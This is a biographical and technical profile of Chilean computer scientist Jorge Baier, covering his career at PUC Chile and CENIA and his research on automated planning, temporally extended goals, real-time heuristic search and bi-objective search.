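# Jorge Baier: career and research in planning, search and engineering education in Chile

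## Education, university posts and the role at CENIA

Jorge Andrés Baier Aranda is a Chilean computer scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC Chile) in Santiago. He works mainly on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. He also designs algorithms for heuristic search, which many planners use. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto, and he has directed the education office of PUC Chile's School of Engineering and published on teaching.

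In *Planificación, preferencias y conocimiento*, an introductory article from about 2013, Baier explains planning with an example in which he has to give a talk the next day in Viña del Mar, a coastal city west of Santiago. He needs to prepare the talk, get to Viña and let other people know his plan. In classical planning, the simplest version of the problem, there is a starting state, a set of actions and a condition that the final state must meet. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects. Travelling to Viña makes "I am in Viña" true and "I am in Santiago" false. The starting state is fully known and every action has exactly one outcome, so a plan is a path through a graph whose points are states of the world.

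The size of that graph is a problem. Twenty blocks on a table can be arranged in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways by Baier's count, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁹ for a Rubik's cube. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a function *h* that estimates how far a state is from the goal. One of the best uses the length of a solution to an easier problem, in which actions never make anything false. The search algorithm A* adds the estimate to the cost so far, *f* = *g* + *h*, and always continues from the state with the lowest *f*. If the traveller has spent 30 minutes getting to the bus terminal and has an estimated 90 to go, *f* is 120. If going by car has taken 20 minutes so far, with an estimated 80 to go, *f* is 100, so A* explores the car route first. As long as *h* never overestimates, A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost. Baier adds that plain A* does very badly on planning problems, and that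 the best planners modify it, for instance by first trying the actions that appear in the solution to the easier problem.

### Degrees and university posts

The fullest outline of his career is *Jorge Andrés Baier Aranda*, a profile on the website of Chile's public research funding agency, the Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo (ANID). It lists his professional title from PUC Chile in 2000 as industrial engineer with a specialization in computing. It also lists two qualifications in "engineering sciences", dated 1999 and 2000, without giving their level. One must be the master's degree in that subject included in the byline of his 2013 article. The other is probably the *licenciatura*, the academic degree that Chilean engineering students complete on the way to the professional title.

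He then worked as a full-time engineer at a company called Netred in 2000 and 2001. In 2001 the Instituto de Ingenieros de Chile, the country's engineering institute, gave him its Marcos Orrego Puelma prize, which that year went to the best engineering students who had graduated in Chile in 2000. The earliest paper listed on *Jorge A. Baier*, his page in the standard computer science bibliography dblp, is a 1999 conference paper with Javier Pinto on a programming language for robots. A joint journal article on planning under uncertainty followed in 2003, and his first papers with Toronto colleagues date from 2006.

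ANID lists him as a full-time associate professor at PUC Chile for the period "2002 – at present". He cannot have held that rank throughout, because he still signed as assistant professor in the article of about 2013. He probably joined the university in 2002 and was an associate professor when the entry was last edited. His promotion must then have come in 2013 or later.

The profile shows no break for his years in Toronto, which also fall within that span. Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist, co-authored twelve of the thirteen papers that dblp lists for him from 2006 to 2009, which roughly indicates when he was working with the group there. He presumably kept his position in Santiago while he studied, a common arrangement for young Chilean academics, but the profile doesn't include the terms.

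There is a small disagreement over when he finished. ANID gives 2010 for the doctorate, and dblp has the same year for the thesis, *Effective Search Techniques for Non-classical Planning via Reformulation*, which is about translating richer planning problems into a form that existing methods can handle. Yet the affiliation note at the top of the same dblp page reads "PhD 2009". Neither source explains the gap. A defence late in 2009 with the degree or the deposited thesis following in 2010 would account for both dates, but that is a guess, and 2010 is the better-supported year. In 2011 the thesis earned him an honourable mention for the best dissertation award of ICAPS, the main international conference on automated planning. (The ANID profile also has a prize from a planning competition in 2006, for software he worked on as a doctoral student.)

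Associate professor is the latest rank on record for Baier, but his current rank is not certain. Escuela de Ingeniería UC's *Claustro profesores, área Ciencia de la Computación* (2023) lists him among the computer science professors of the School of Engineering's doctoral programme in July 2023, but it gives research areas and no ranks. The School's list for its August 2026 awards ceremony, *Premiaciones Ceremonia San Agustin 2026 nomina final* (2026), includes only two promotions to full professor, Marcos Sepúlveda and Matías Hube, so Baier was not promoted in that round. He could have been promoted in an earlier year, though nothing points to that.

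ANID's profile is partly out of date. It lists publications from as late as 2020, but the "current students" it names were publishing with him around 2016 to 2018. It also includes an article on carbon structures formed by plasma jets, with physicists among the listed collaborators. This is far from his work on planning and search, and may be a database error. The School's own research portal understates his recent activity. In March 2026, the newest papers on Escuela de Ingeniería UC's *Jorge Andres Baier* page were from 2023, while dblp already had four from 2024.

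### The Directorate of Education in Engineering

Baier's main administrative post has been Director of Education in Engineering, which he held by 2020. *Memoria ING 2020* (Escuela de Ingeniería UC, 2023), the School's annual report for that year, lists him in the School's management alongside the directors of undergraduate studies, postgraduate studies and research. The School had 5,755 undergraduates and 1,206 postgraduates at the time.

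The office works on teaching in the degree programmes, which are run by their own directors. According to Escuela de Ingeniería UC's *Dirección de Educación en Ingeniería*, the unit's website, its staff advise lecturers on their courses, manage the School's teaching assistants, and build the surveys that the School uses to monitor teaching, including the *Encuesta de Carga Académica*, a survey of academic workload. They also analyse the questionnaires in which students assess their teachers. More recently, the office has added "wellbeing assistants", who support students having difficulty with their studies.

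Isabel Hilliger, the deputy director under Baier, is responsible for measurement, evaluation and quality, and Gabriel Astudillo is a coordinator in that area. Other coordinators look after continuous improvement, teacher development and the assistants, and one staff member leads work on software tools. Hilliger and Astudillo have also co-written several studies of teaching with Baier, so the office is partly a research group as well as a service.

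The director also sits on the School's Interdepartmental Board, which advises on policies and projects. The dean chairs the board, which also includes the department heads and the directors of the School's offices. Escuela de Ingeniería UC's *Interdepartmental Board* lists Baier as a member and Loreto Valenzuela as dean. In 2020 the dean was Juan Carlos de la Llera, so Baier remained director through at least one change of dean.

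It is less certain whether Baier is still director at the end of 2026. The unit's website still listed him as director in January 2026, but the page may not have been revised for some time, since it has a counter for courses surveyed in 2023 and its latest publications are from that year. The board's page is even weaker evidence because it lists Miguel Nussbaum as head of the Department of Computer Science. The department's 2026 news page, headed by *Hans Löbel se refiere al lanzamiento de Nova-IA* (Departamento de Ciencia de la Computación UC, 2026), names Valeria Herskovic as chair and reports that the university has made Nussbaum an emeritus professor. The board's page could therefore be out of date about Baier too. Baier was director in 2020 and probably still director in 2023 or later, and neither the unit's page nor the board's names a successor.

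### CENIA

Baier is also affiliated with the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), Chile's national centre for artificial intelligence research. Its core funding is public. ANID's *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021) lists the grant, which runs from 2021 to 2025, under a programme of "basal" funding for scientific and technological centres of excellence. Basal funding supports the running of a centre over several years rather than a single project. PUC Chile, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez sponsored the application.

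CENIA was at first legally part of PUC Chile. According to the centre's management in CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), hiring and spending had to follow the university's procedures and timetables, which did not always suit the centre or its funder. The university could offer CENIA's staff only temporary contracts, which made it hard to attract people with permanent jobs elsewhere. The centre became an independent non-profit corporation in its second year, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024). Its board consists of one member for each founding university, a representative of industry, one of the principal investigators, and the centre's director.

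When CENIA became independent, it was expected to raise part of its own funding. Private sources and competitive public tenders supplied 2% of its income in the first year and more than 22% in the second, against a target of 20%. For the third year, CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) puts earnings from technology transfer (contracts to develop AI systems for companies and public bodies) at US$644,000. The report gives this as over 27% of the *basal* income in one place, which would put the core grant at a little under US$2.4 million a year, but as 27% of the *total* in the summary. Either way, CENIA still depended mainly on the state, and it sends ANID financial reports every quarter.

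The research itself has five lines:

- Deep learning for vision and language, the largest group in 2024, which works on recognising images and processing text with neural networks.
- Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic and explicit reasoning.
- Brain-inspired AI, where neuroscientists and psychologists study how nervous systems learn, in the hope of carrying the principles over to machines.
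- Physics-informed machine learning, which builds knowledge of physical systems into learning methods.
- Human-centred AI, on fairness, transparency and the effects of AI on society.

Baier belongs to the second research line, neuro-symbolic AI. In its 2022 report, CENIA argued that neural networks need a great deal of data, generalise poorly to unfamiliar domains and make decisions that are hard to explain, and that symbolic representations of knowledge could help with all three problems. Planning fits on the symbolic side because a planner works from explicit descriptions of actions and their effects. The fit is imperfect, though, and the lines organise people as much as topics. In the following year's report, CENIA placed new techniques in heuristic search under the first line, vision and language, but kept Baier and his frequent co-author Carlos Hernández in the second.

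CENIA's annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list Baier in the neuro-symbolic line as an *investigador asociado*, or associate researcher. So does ANID's *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, a fact sheet updated in December 2024, which has fourteen people in that category. Associate researchers rank below the principal investigators, two of whom lead each line, and are separate from the smaller group of researchers whom CENIA employs full time. A scientific committee coordinates yearly evaluations of the centre's researchers and uses them to decide on changes of category, but Baier's category stayed the same over these three years.

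In its 2022 report, CENIA lists among its prizes a distinguished paper award at AAAI-22, a leading AI conference, for a paper on search with two competing costs. It credits the prize to its own two researchers, Baier and Hernández, and leaves out the first author, Nicolás Rivera. CENIA also mentions a second conference paper, on search by agents that must act under time pressure, which Baier wrote with Rodrigo Toro and the master's student Jaime Middleton, both also at the centre.

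The latest evidence of Baier's role at CENIA is the centre's 2024 report, completed in March 2025. The centre's original grant period ended in 2025. Álvaro Soto, who had led CENIA from the start, was still its director when TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* (2025) appeared on 24 December of that year. By the end of October 2026, Pablo Barceló had succeeded him. Barceló's plans include a new version of Latam-GPT, the centre's language model for Latin America, and a network of regional centres to share AI capacity, according to Zecchetto's *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (2026) in the business newspaper *Diario Financiero*. Barceló comes from the same CENIA research line as Baier, the neuro-symbolic one. All three annual reports list him as one of its two principal investigators, and CENIA's *Líneas de investigación* still listed him in that position in September 2026.

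## Doctoral research at Toronto: planning with preferences and goals over time

Much of Baier's planning research goes back to his doctorate at the University of Toronto, where Sheila McIlraith supervised him. Classical planning had become far faster since about 2000, when planners began to compute their own heuristics. In *Effective Search Techniques for Non-Classical Planning via Reformulation*, Baier (2010) set out to bring that speed to problems that do not fit the classical definition. His main example is a program that arranges a conference trip by combining web services. The program does not know the fares in advance. A booking service both provides information and changes the world, by reserving a seat and charging a card. The traveller may also want to book the hotel only after the flight, and may prefer some airlines to others.

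Baier translates the richer problem into a classical or nearly classical one and gives the result to an existing planner. Improvements in classical planners then carry over without further work, and a user can apply several translations in sequence. The method also provides a baseline for specialised planners, since a classical technique adapted for goals over time, for example, is worth having only if it beats the original technique on the translated problem. However, the translated problem can be much larger than the original.

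### Why planning needs a heuristic

Baier writes a classical planning problem as (*I*, *A*, *G*), where *I* is the initial state, *A* the actions and *G* the goal. Each action *a* is a pair (prec(*a*), eff(*a*)) of preconditions and effects. The effects are the facts that the action makes true (positive effects) or false (negative effects).

Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, can search the graph of states without a heuristic, but in practice the graph is far too large. For *n* blocks on a table, the number of states is

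Σ (n!/k!) · C(n−1, k−1), summed over k from 1 to n,

a formula that Baier credits to his student Nicolás Rivera. Here *k* is the number of towers, and each term counts the ways of stacking the blocks into that many towers. Three blocks have 6 arrangements with one tower, 6 with two and 1 with three, so 13 in all. For twenty blocks the formula gives the 3 × 10²⁰ mentioned earlier. A computer that examined a billion states every second would need about 9,500 years to go through them.

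Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Sometimes the shortest plan is exponentially long. For example, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Many individual domains are much easier than this. In the blocks world, a person can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-complete, but finding any plan takes polynomial time. The difficulty is getting good results from a general program with no advice about the domain.

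The heuristic described earlier, which ignores negative effects, works without such advice. Suppose Baier's goal is to have given his talk in Viña del Mar and to be back in Santiago. The real plan has three steps: travel, talk, travel back. In the simplified problem, going to Viña does not make "I am in Santiago" false, so the estimate is only two steps. FF, an influential planner from 2001, computes such estimates in polynomial time by building layers of facts. The first layer contains the facts that hold now, and each new layer adds every fact that some applicable action could make true, until all the goal facts appear. FF then works backwards through the layers to pick out actions that achieve the goal, and the number of these actions is the estimate.

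Missing the return trip does little harm in this problem. On other problems, according to Baier, the same simplification leads to decisions so bad that the best planners of the time failed on tasks any person would find trivial. In 2009 he and Adi Botea proposed heuristics that correct for this in many cases, but the heuristics take longer to compute, which he admits makes them hard to apply.

### Translating a goal over time

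A classical goal describes only the final state, so it cannot express requirements such as "deliver the priority packages before the regular mail" or "always keep a quarter of a tank of fuel". Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express them, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An earlier planner, TLPlan, accepted LTL goals, but it searched blindly and used the formula only to discard states that had already violated it. This works well for the fuel requirement but doesn't help with "eventually get home", because the formula alone never shows that getting home has become impossible.

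In *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, Baier and McIlraith (2006) made it possible to use heuristics when planning for such goals. They translated each goal from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) into an automaton, a machine that reads a plan's states one by one and changes state in response, and then encoded the automaton in the planning problem. Their version of LTL covers only finite sequences because plans end. Standard LTL leads to automata that must pass through an accepting state infinitely often, which is awkward to express as a goal for a finite plan.

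Take a robot that starts in a corridor and has to visit two rooms, A before B. If *a* means "the robot is in A" and *b* means "the robot is in B", the goal is

(¬b U a) ∧ ◇b,

or "not in B until in A, and eventually in B". The translation first separates what this requires now from what it requires later. "Not in B until in A" holds if the robot is in A now, or if it is not in B now and the same condition holds from the next state on. Repeated use of such rules leaves only a few different sets of outstanding requirements, which become the states of the automaton. In a simplified version there are three:

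- State 0: the robot has visited neither room. Entering A leads to state 1. Entering B leads nowhere, because the order is already wrong.
- State 1: the robot has visited A but not B. Entering B leads to state 2.
- State 2: the robot has visited both rooms in the right order. This is the accepting state.

The planning problem then gets a new fact E for each automaton state, and a fact Prev that records whether that E was true before the latest action. A rule defines each E. For state 1 the rule is

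E₁ = (Prev₀ and in A) or (Prev₁ and not in B).

The new goal is E₂, which is an ordinary condition on the final state. One successful plan looks like this:

| Action | Robot's position | True automaton fact |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | corridor | E₀ |
| go to A | A | E₁ |
| go back to the corridor | corridor | E₁ |
| go to B | B | E₂ (goal reached) |

If the robot goes straight from the corridor to B, none of the three facts is true afterwards, and none can become true later. A planner can therefore abandon the branch, much as TLPlan would. A heuristic planner can now also measure progress. E₂ depends on E₁, and E₁ depends on a visit to A, so the estimated distance to the goal includes that visit.

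Baier and McIlraith tested the translation with an extension of FF on 64 problems about travel, parcel delivery and a robot moving between rooms. This method solved 60, and TLPlan solved 35. On 16 of the 35 that both solved, the new method was at least 100 times faster, although its plans were sometimes slightly longer. They had even given TLPlan extra hand-written advice, because without it TLPlan exceeded the one-gigabyte memory limit on most of the problems.

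The comparison is still fairly easy to win, because TLPlan had no heuristic and Baier and McIlraith wrote the benchmarks themselves, as no standard ones existed for such goals. They call the results good but "not surprising". The thesis adds a comparison with an older planner by Froduald Kabanza and Sylvie Thiébaux, which also uses automata but not heuristics. On the last of 15 robot problems, the translation led to a 115-step plan in 4.5 seconds, while the older planner took 43 seconds to find a 300-step plan, even with hand-written hints.

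In the worst case, the automaton produced by the translation can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. To check "eventually p₁ and eventually p₂ and … and eventually pₙ", a single automaton must track which of the *n* conditions have already been true, which takes 2ⁿ states, or more than a million for 20 conditions. Building one small automaton per condition and requiring all of them to accept avoids this, because the total size then grows only in proportion to *n*. Splitting the formula does not always help, but in the tests the number of states never exceeded the size of the formula.

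In *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*, Torres and Baier (2015) removed the exponential worst case by using alternating automata, which can split into several branches that must all succeed. A list of *n* conditions then needs about *n* branches instead of 2ⁿ states. Unlike the earlier translation, the new one does not track every possible run of the automaton at once, so it leaves some of the choices to the planner. Torres and Baier proved that every plan for the translated problem satisfies the original goal and that no solvable problem becomes unsolvable. In tests, the new translation did much better than existing methods on some classes of formulas but also had weaknesses, so a smaller translation is not always easier to solve.

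Automaton size is still a practical problem in planning where the outcomes of actions are random. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, call it a major factor in how far the leading approach scales, and propose a way to reduce the number of states. Heuristics were the other gap. Baier wrote in about 2013 that it was not known whether the existing ones were the best choice for goals over time, and that no published study had seriously examined the question.

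### Preferences and the 2006 competition

Unlike a goal, a preference can be given up if satisfying it demands too much. Temporally extended preferences concern the course of a plan. In one example from the thesis, a robot should visit a recharging station at some point after carrying a heavy object. A formula sets how much each violation matters. In another of Baier's examples, the planner has to minimise the number of actions plus 40 points for each time the robot picks up a heavy block and 20 points if a truck ends up in the wrong place. Under this formula, a plan of 18 actions with no violations scores 18, which is better than the 32 scored by a plan of 12 actions that leaves the truck in the wrong place.

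*A heuristic search approach to planning with temporally extended preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, 2009) describes HPlan-P, a planner for such problems. The planner reuses the automata to turn each preference about the course of the plan into a preference about the final state. The result is still not a classical problem, because the planner may leave preferences unsatisfied. Baier and his colleagues therefore had to write new heuristics and a new search algorithm, which they built on top of TLPlan.

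HPlan-P first looks for any plan that reaches the compulsory goal, ignoring the preferences. It then restarts the search, still putting distance to the goal first but breaking ties with estimates of how good the final score could be. Each plan it reports must be better than the last, and it drops a partial plan as soon as an optimistic estimate of its final score is no better than the best score so far.

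One of these estimates balances the value of a preference against the difficulty of satisfying it. It uses the same layers as FF and gives less credit for preferences that first become reachable in later layers:

D = M₀ + Σ (Mᵢ₊₁ − Mᵢ) · rⁱ,

where Mᵢ is the score in layer *i* and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the current score is 60, a preference worth 20 points becomes reachable in layer 1, and one worth 40 in layer 3. With *r* = 0.3, the easy preference lowers the estimate by its full 20 points. The hard one lowers it by only 40 × 0.09 = 3.6, so D is 36.4. The planner never has to decide in advance which preferences to pursue.

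HPlan-P can find an optimal plan without the usual method of guiding the search with a heuristic that never overestimates, as in A*. Such heuristics tend to perform badly in planning. HPlan-P needs a safe estimate only when it drops partial plans, and it has one as long as violating more preferences or adding useless actions never improves the score. If the search runs until nothing is left to explore, the last plan it found is optimal. HPlan-P also needs no upper limit on the length of the plan. On large problems, the search will often run out of time or memory first, and the user gets the best plan found so far without a proof that it is optimal.

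HPlan-P took part in the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006. Gerevini, Bonet and Givan (2006), in the competition booklet *Fifth International Planning Competition*, credit the Toronto paper to Baier, Jeremy Hussell, Fahiem Bacchus and McIlraith. The planner earned a citation for "distinguished performance" in the Qualitative Preferences track, presumably the 2006 prize listed in Baier's ANID profile. SGPlan5 was the overall winner among planners that don't guarantee optimal plans.

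In one respect this is better evidence than the tests of LTL goals, because the organisers, not the entrants, chose the problems. But a competition compares whole programs, so the result doesn't show how much was due to the heuristics, the pruning or efficient code, some of which Bacchus wrote. The result also depends on who enters and what the problems are like. HPlan-P could not handle numerical quantities or actions with durations, but the qualitative track required neither. Baier's thesis partly separates the causes with experiments on problems from two of the competition's tracks. The new heuristics improved performance, and pruning was sometimes critical to finding good plans.

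In 2009 Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith presented a new planner whose plans were as good as or better than those of HPlan-P and SGPlan5 in all but a few cases. They described those two as the top performers in the competition's preference tracks. The new planner works with hierarchical task networks, which are recipes for breaking a task into smaller ones. The two older planners did not have this knowledge in this form, so the results reflect the value of good recipes as much as the quality of the search.

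Baier later called HPlan-P's performance in the competition only "acceptable". He and his student León Illanes had found many problems that people consider easy but that were very hard for the preference planners of the time. He blamed the heuristics, which he said were still very bad when preferences are involved. It also seemed unreasonable to him that the best search algorithm he knew for finding better and better plans threw away everything from earlier rounds. HPlan-P also restarts from scratch after its first plan. He wanted a planner to learn which pieces of a plan satisfy which preferences and to reuse those pieces.

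### Programs, diagnosis and controllers

Baier applied reformulation to programs as well as goals. In 2007 work with Christian Fritz and McIlraith, a user writes part of a program and leaves some choices open. A delivery program might say "while packages remain, choose one, load it and drive somewhere" without naming the package or the place. The translation combines the program and the planning problem into a single planning problem that contains no program, and its plans are exactly those that follow the original program. Any planner that accepts the standard planning language can then make the open choices. On familiar benchmarks, Baier found that combining programs with heuristics worked better than using heuristics alone or programs with blind search.

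People also reuse procedures they have already worked out. Baier points out that he does not plan his trip to the university from scratch every morning. Research on planners that acquire such knowledge had progressed by about 2013, but he thought these planners were still far behind simpler approaches, such as combining several existing planners in a portfolio.

The last problem in the thesis is planning with programs that gather information as they run, like the flight-booking service. Under certain conditions, Baier and McIlraith could replace a program with a single action that has the same effects on the world and on what the agent knows. They first published this result in 2006. Their 2022 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, "Knowledge-based programs as building blocks for planning", appears to address the same question. It is the most recent of eleven joint publications that dblp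 lists after 2009, by which time Baier's doctoral work was largely complete.

Several of the others are about diagnosis. In 2010 Shirin Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith used planners to find faults in systems that change over time. They included possible faults among the actions and made the observed behaviour the goal, so that a plan was a sequence of events, faults included, that would explain the observations. Baier considers this an effective use of planners for a problem they were not designed for. The work also led to a new type of problem, assumption-based planning, in which a planner with incomplete knowledge may make assumptions about the world. He acknowledged that good planners for it did not yet exist.

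In 2017 and 2018 Baier returned to LTL with McIlraith, Alberto Camacho and Christian Muise. They first extended the automaton translations, including the one by Torres and Baier, to actions with several possible outcomes. They then turned to synthesis, the task of building a controller that satisfies an LTL formula whatever its surroundings do. A lift controller, for example, must eventually answer every call, no matter when people press the buttons. The group showed that synthesis corresponds to planning with uncertain outcomes. Each move by the surroundings becomes one possible outcome of an action, and a plan that succeeds for all outcomes is a controller. dblp lists four papers on synthesis from 2018, including one on SynKit, a tool that offers synthesis as a service.

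## Search algorithms developed in Chile with students and colleagues

In Chile, Baier has worked mostly on search algorithms, mainly with Carlos Hernández, who signs some papers as Hernández Ulloa. dblp lists more than forty joint publications from 2010 to 2024, though several are short and long versions of the same work. Hernández was at a university in Concepción in 2012, and later at the Universidad Andrés Bello and the Universidad San Sebastián. Sven Koenig, of the University of Southern California, co-wrote eight of these publications and had earlier helped design the two algorithms from which Baier and Hernández started.

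### Real-time search and heuristic depressions

Video game companies allow on the order of a millisecond for pathfinding, which is too little to plan a character's whole route. A robot crossing unknown ground has a similar problem. In real-time heuristic search, the agent computes for a short, fixed time, moves, and repeats. It detects obstacles only in neighbouring cells and treats unseen cells as free.

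One of the two earlier algorithms, Real-Time Adaptive A* (RTAA*), repeats three steps:

1. Look ahead. The agent runs A* from its current position but stops after examining *k* states. The states it has reached but not yet examined form the frontier.
2. Learn. It takes the lowest *f* on the frontier, *f*\*, and sets *h*(*s*) = *f*\* − *g*(*s*) for every state *s* that it has examined.
3. Move. It heads for the frontier state with the lowest *f*, and stops if it finds an obstacle on the way.

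The new estimates never exceed the true remaining cost, because any route to the goal has to cross the frontier. A route through *s* therefore costs at least *f*\*, and since reaching *s* accounts for *g*(*s*) of that, the rest costs at least *f*\* − *g*(*s*).

The trouble comes from regions where the heuristic is far too low. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, which first appeared as a journal article in 2012, call a connected region *D* a depression if

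*h*(*s*) < *k*(*s*, *s*′) + *h*(*s*′)

for every state *s* inside it and every state *s*′ on its border. Here *k*(*s*, *s*′) is the cost of the cheapest path from *s* to *s*′ through the region. In other words, the estimate at *s* is lower than the cost of leaving plus the estimate at the exit.

For example, a dead-end corridor might have four cells, numbered from the entrance, with the goal just behind the end wall. The straight-line estimates of the distance to the goal are 5, 4, 3 and 2. An agent that looks one step ahead walks to cell 4, finds the wall, raises the estimate there from 2 to 4 and steps back to cell 3. The cells on both sides of it now have an estimate of 4. Depending on how the algorithm breaks ties, the agent may return to cell 4 and raise its estimate again before heading for the exit. In a large depression, an agent may have to visit many cells several times before the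 estimates are high enough for it to leave.

In Hernández and Baier's solution, the agent chooses the frontier state whose estimate has risen least since the start and uses *f* only to break ties. In the corridor, the estimate for cell 4 has risen by 2 and the one for cell 2 has not changed, so the agent goes to cell 2 and then straight out. They reason that the original heuristic tends to be more wrong deep inside a depression than near its border, so a small change suggests that the border is close. In a simpler version, the agent marks every state whose estimate has risen and avoids marked states when it can. Hernández and Baier proved that a state is in a depression when the agent first marks it.

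Hernández and Baier proved that an agent that turns away from the most promising state still always reaches the goal if the map is finite, a route exists, every move is reversible and the initial heuristic is consistent, which means that it never drops by more than the cost of a step. If the agent never arrived, it would eventually stop discovering obstacles, and its estimates would stop rising because they can never exceed the true costs. It would then have to move in a loop. If it always moved to the state with the lowest *f*, the estimate would fall at every move and could not return to its starting value, as a loop requires. If it sometimes chose another state, the amount by which the estimate had risen would drop at that point and never grow again along the loop, which is also impossible. They also proved that the route becomes optimal if the agent repeats the same trip often enough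 and keeps what it has learned.

The tests used twelve maps from the games *Dragon Age* and *StarCraft* and four mazes, with 500 random trips on each and ten values of *k*. In the 60,000 runs on game maps, the new version of RTAA* found a shorter route than the original in 71.2% of cases, one of equal length in 20.5% and a longer one in 8.3%. In the mazes, its route was shorter in 78.0% of runs and longer in 19.4%. The improvement was largest when the agent could look only a little way ahead, where its routes were about a tenth as long. On game maps, the new version with *k* = 16 found shorter routes than RTAA* with *k* = 64, in less than half the time per planning step.

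The method has weaknesses, some of which Hernández and Baier found themselves. In a maze with corridors four cells wide, the improvement nearly disappeared for large values of *k*. They think the agent quickly learns about both walls of a narrow corridor, raises the estimates across its whole width and so blocks a good path. They also built a grid on which the marking version can do arbitrarily worse than the original, because it explores everything behind two walls before it returns to its starting cell. The marking version also learns slowly over repeated trips, since it updates fewer states. They left out maps the agent knows in advance, since other algorithms already did better on those.

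The test uses maps from real games, but it is simple because the agent moves exactly as planned and obstacles stay where they are. The proof also excludes one-way moves, such as jumping off a ledge. Baier, Hernández and Roberto Asín studied non-reversible graphs, which allow such moves, in a 2016 article on a different real-time method.

### Searching with two costs

A lorry carrying dangerous chemicals should take a route that is short and exposes few people if there is an accident, but there may be no route that is best on both measures. One route dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. Bi-objective search aims to find the routes that no other route dominates, known as the Pareto-optimal set.

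This makes the search harder. A longer path to a junction may be safer, so the algorithm has to keep several paths to the same junction. Each time it finds a new one, it must check whether an earlier path dominates it. Older algorithms must also check whether the new path dominates any earlier ones. These checks take longer as the number of paths grows.

At the ICAPS conference in 2020, Hernández Ulloa, Yeoh and colleagues, in *A Simple and Fast Bi-Objective Search Algorithm*, reduced every check to comparisons with stored numbers. Baier and Koenig were among the co-authors. Their algorithm, BOA\*, processes paths in order of the first cost. Suppose it takes up three paths to the same state, with costs (3, 9), (5, 6) and (6, 7):

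- (3, 9) is the first path to the state, so BOA\* keeps it and stores 9 as the lowest second cost.
- (5, 6) is worse on the first cost but better on the second, since 6 is below 9. BOA\* keeps it and stores 6.
- (6, 7) has a second cost of 7, which is not below 6. BOA\* discards it.

The discarded path is useless because (5, 6) beats it on both costs. BOA\* can discard it without looking up (5, 6). Every earlier path is at least as good on the first cost, so a new path can be worth keeping only if it improves on the best second cost so far. If (6, 7) came before (5, 6), the algorithm would keep (6, 7) at first and have to delete it later.

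The order has to hold for paths to the same state, although BOA\* sorts its queue by *f*, which here has one component for each cost. With a consistent heuristic, *f* never falls along a path, so its first component never falls between one path BOA\* takes from the queue and the next. Two paths to the same state have the same estimate to the goal, so their costs so far come in the same order as their *f* values. BOA\* also drops a path if its estimated final second cost is no lower than that of a complete route it has already found.

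In the longer journal version, *Simple and efficient bi-objective search algorithms via fast dominance checks* (2023), Hernández, Yeoh and colleagues credit the idea of the single comparison to Pulido, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, who used it in 2015 in an algorithm called NAMOA\*dr. That algorithm still compared each new path with all the paths to the same state that were waiting in the queue. BOA\* skips that comparison and checks each path only when its turn comes. As a result, it creates about 4% more search nodes, but the time per check does not grow with the number of paths.

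Hernández and colleagues proved that BOA\* returns exactly one route for each Pareto-optimal pair of costs. The main step is that BOA\* discards a path only after processing another that is at least as good on both costs. If both paths lead to the same state, any continuation of the discarded path can also follow the other one, and neither total cost will be higher. If the other path is already a complete route, no continuation of the discarded path can beat it.

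The 2023 tests used American road maps, with 50 trips per map and distance and travel time as the two objectives. The table shows average running times in seconds, counting each unsolved trip as 3,600 seconds, the time limit. The last column is for BOA\* with the older, slower kind of check.

| Map | Average number of routes in the answer | BOA\* | NAMOA\*dr | BOA\* with slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
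| New York City | 199 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.94 |
| Florida | 739 | 3.33 | 7.42 | 180.62 |
| Great Lakes | 6,057 | 237.86 | 815.42 | 2,852.85 |

The last column is the best evidence that the checks matter, because the rest of the algorithm is the same. On Florida, they make the search 54 times faster. The gain over NAMOA\*dr, which already had some of the fast checks, is much smaller and comes mostly from hard trips. On a typical Florida trip the two were almost equal, with median times of 0.36 and 0.39 seconds. On the Great Lakes map, BOA\* solved all 50 trips within the hour and NAMOA\*dr solved 44. In the 2020 paper, the advantage on Florida was larger, 4.3 times instead of 2.2, but the tests ran on a different computer.

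Hernández and colleagues also tested the algorithms on the transport of hazardous material in Santiago. The second objective was to minimize the number of students exposed in an accident, based on 244 schools with more than a thousand students each. BOA\* took 0.61 milliseconds on average and NAMOA\*dr took 0.62, so the new checks made no practical difference on this small map of 2,212 points. Both were far faster than earlier models from operations research, which needed several seconds to find only part of the answer.

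These tests are simpler than real routing because travel times on the road maps are fixed and don't change with traffic. The heuristic was also perfect, because the program first computed the exact distance and time from every point to the goal. This is quick on a road map but impossible in many planning problems, where the graph is too large to explore in full.

The full set of Pareto-optimal routes can be larger than anyone wants. One Great Lakes trip had 17,606, many of which used almost the same roads. Baier, Hernández and Nicolás Rivera addressed this in their prize-winning AAAI-22 paper on approximating the full set with a subset. In 2024, they and Pablo Araneda published a short paper on finding a small, diverse selection of routes.

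### Searching with a learned guide

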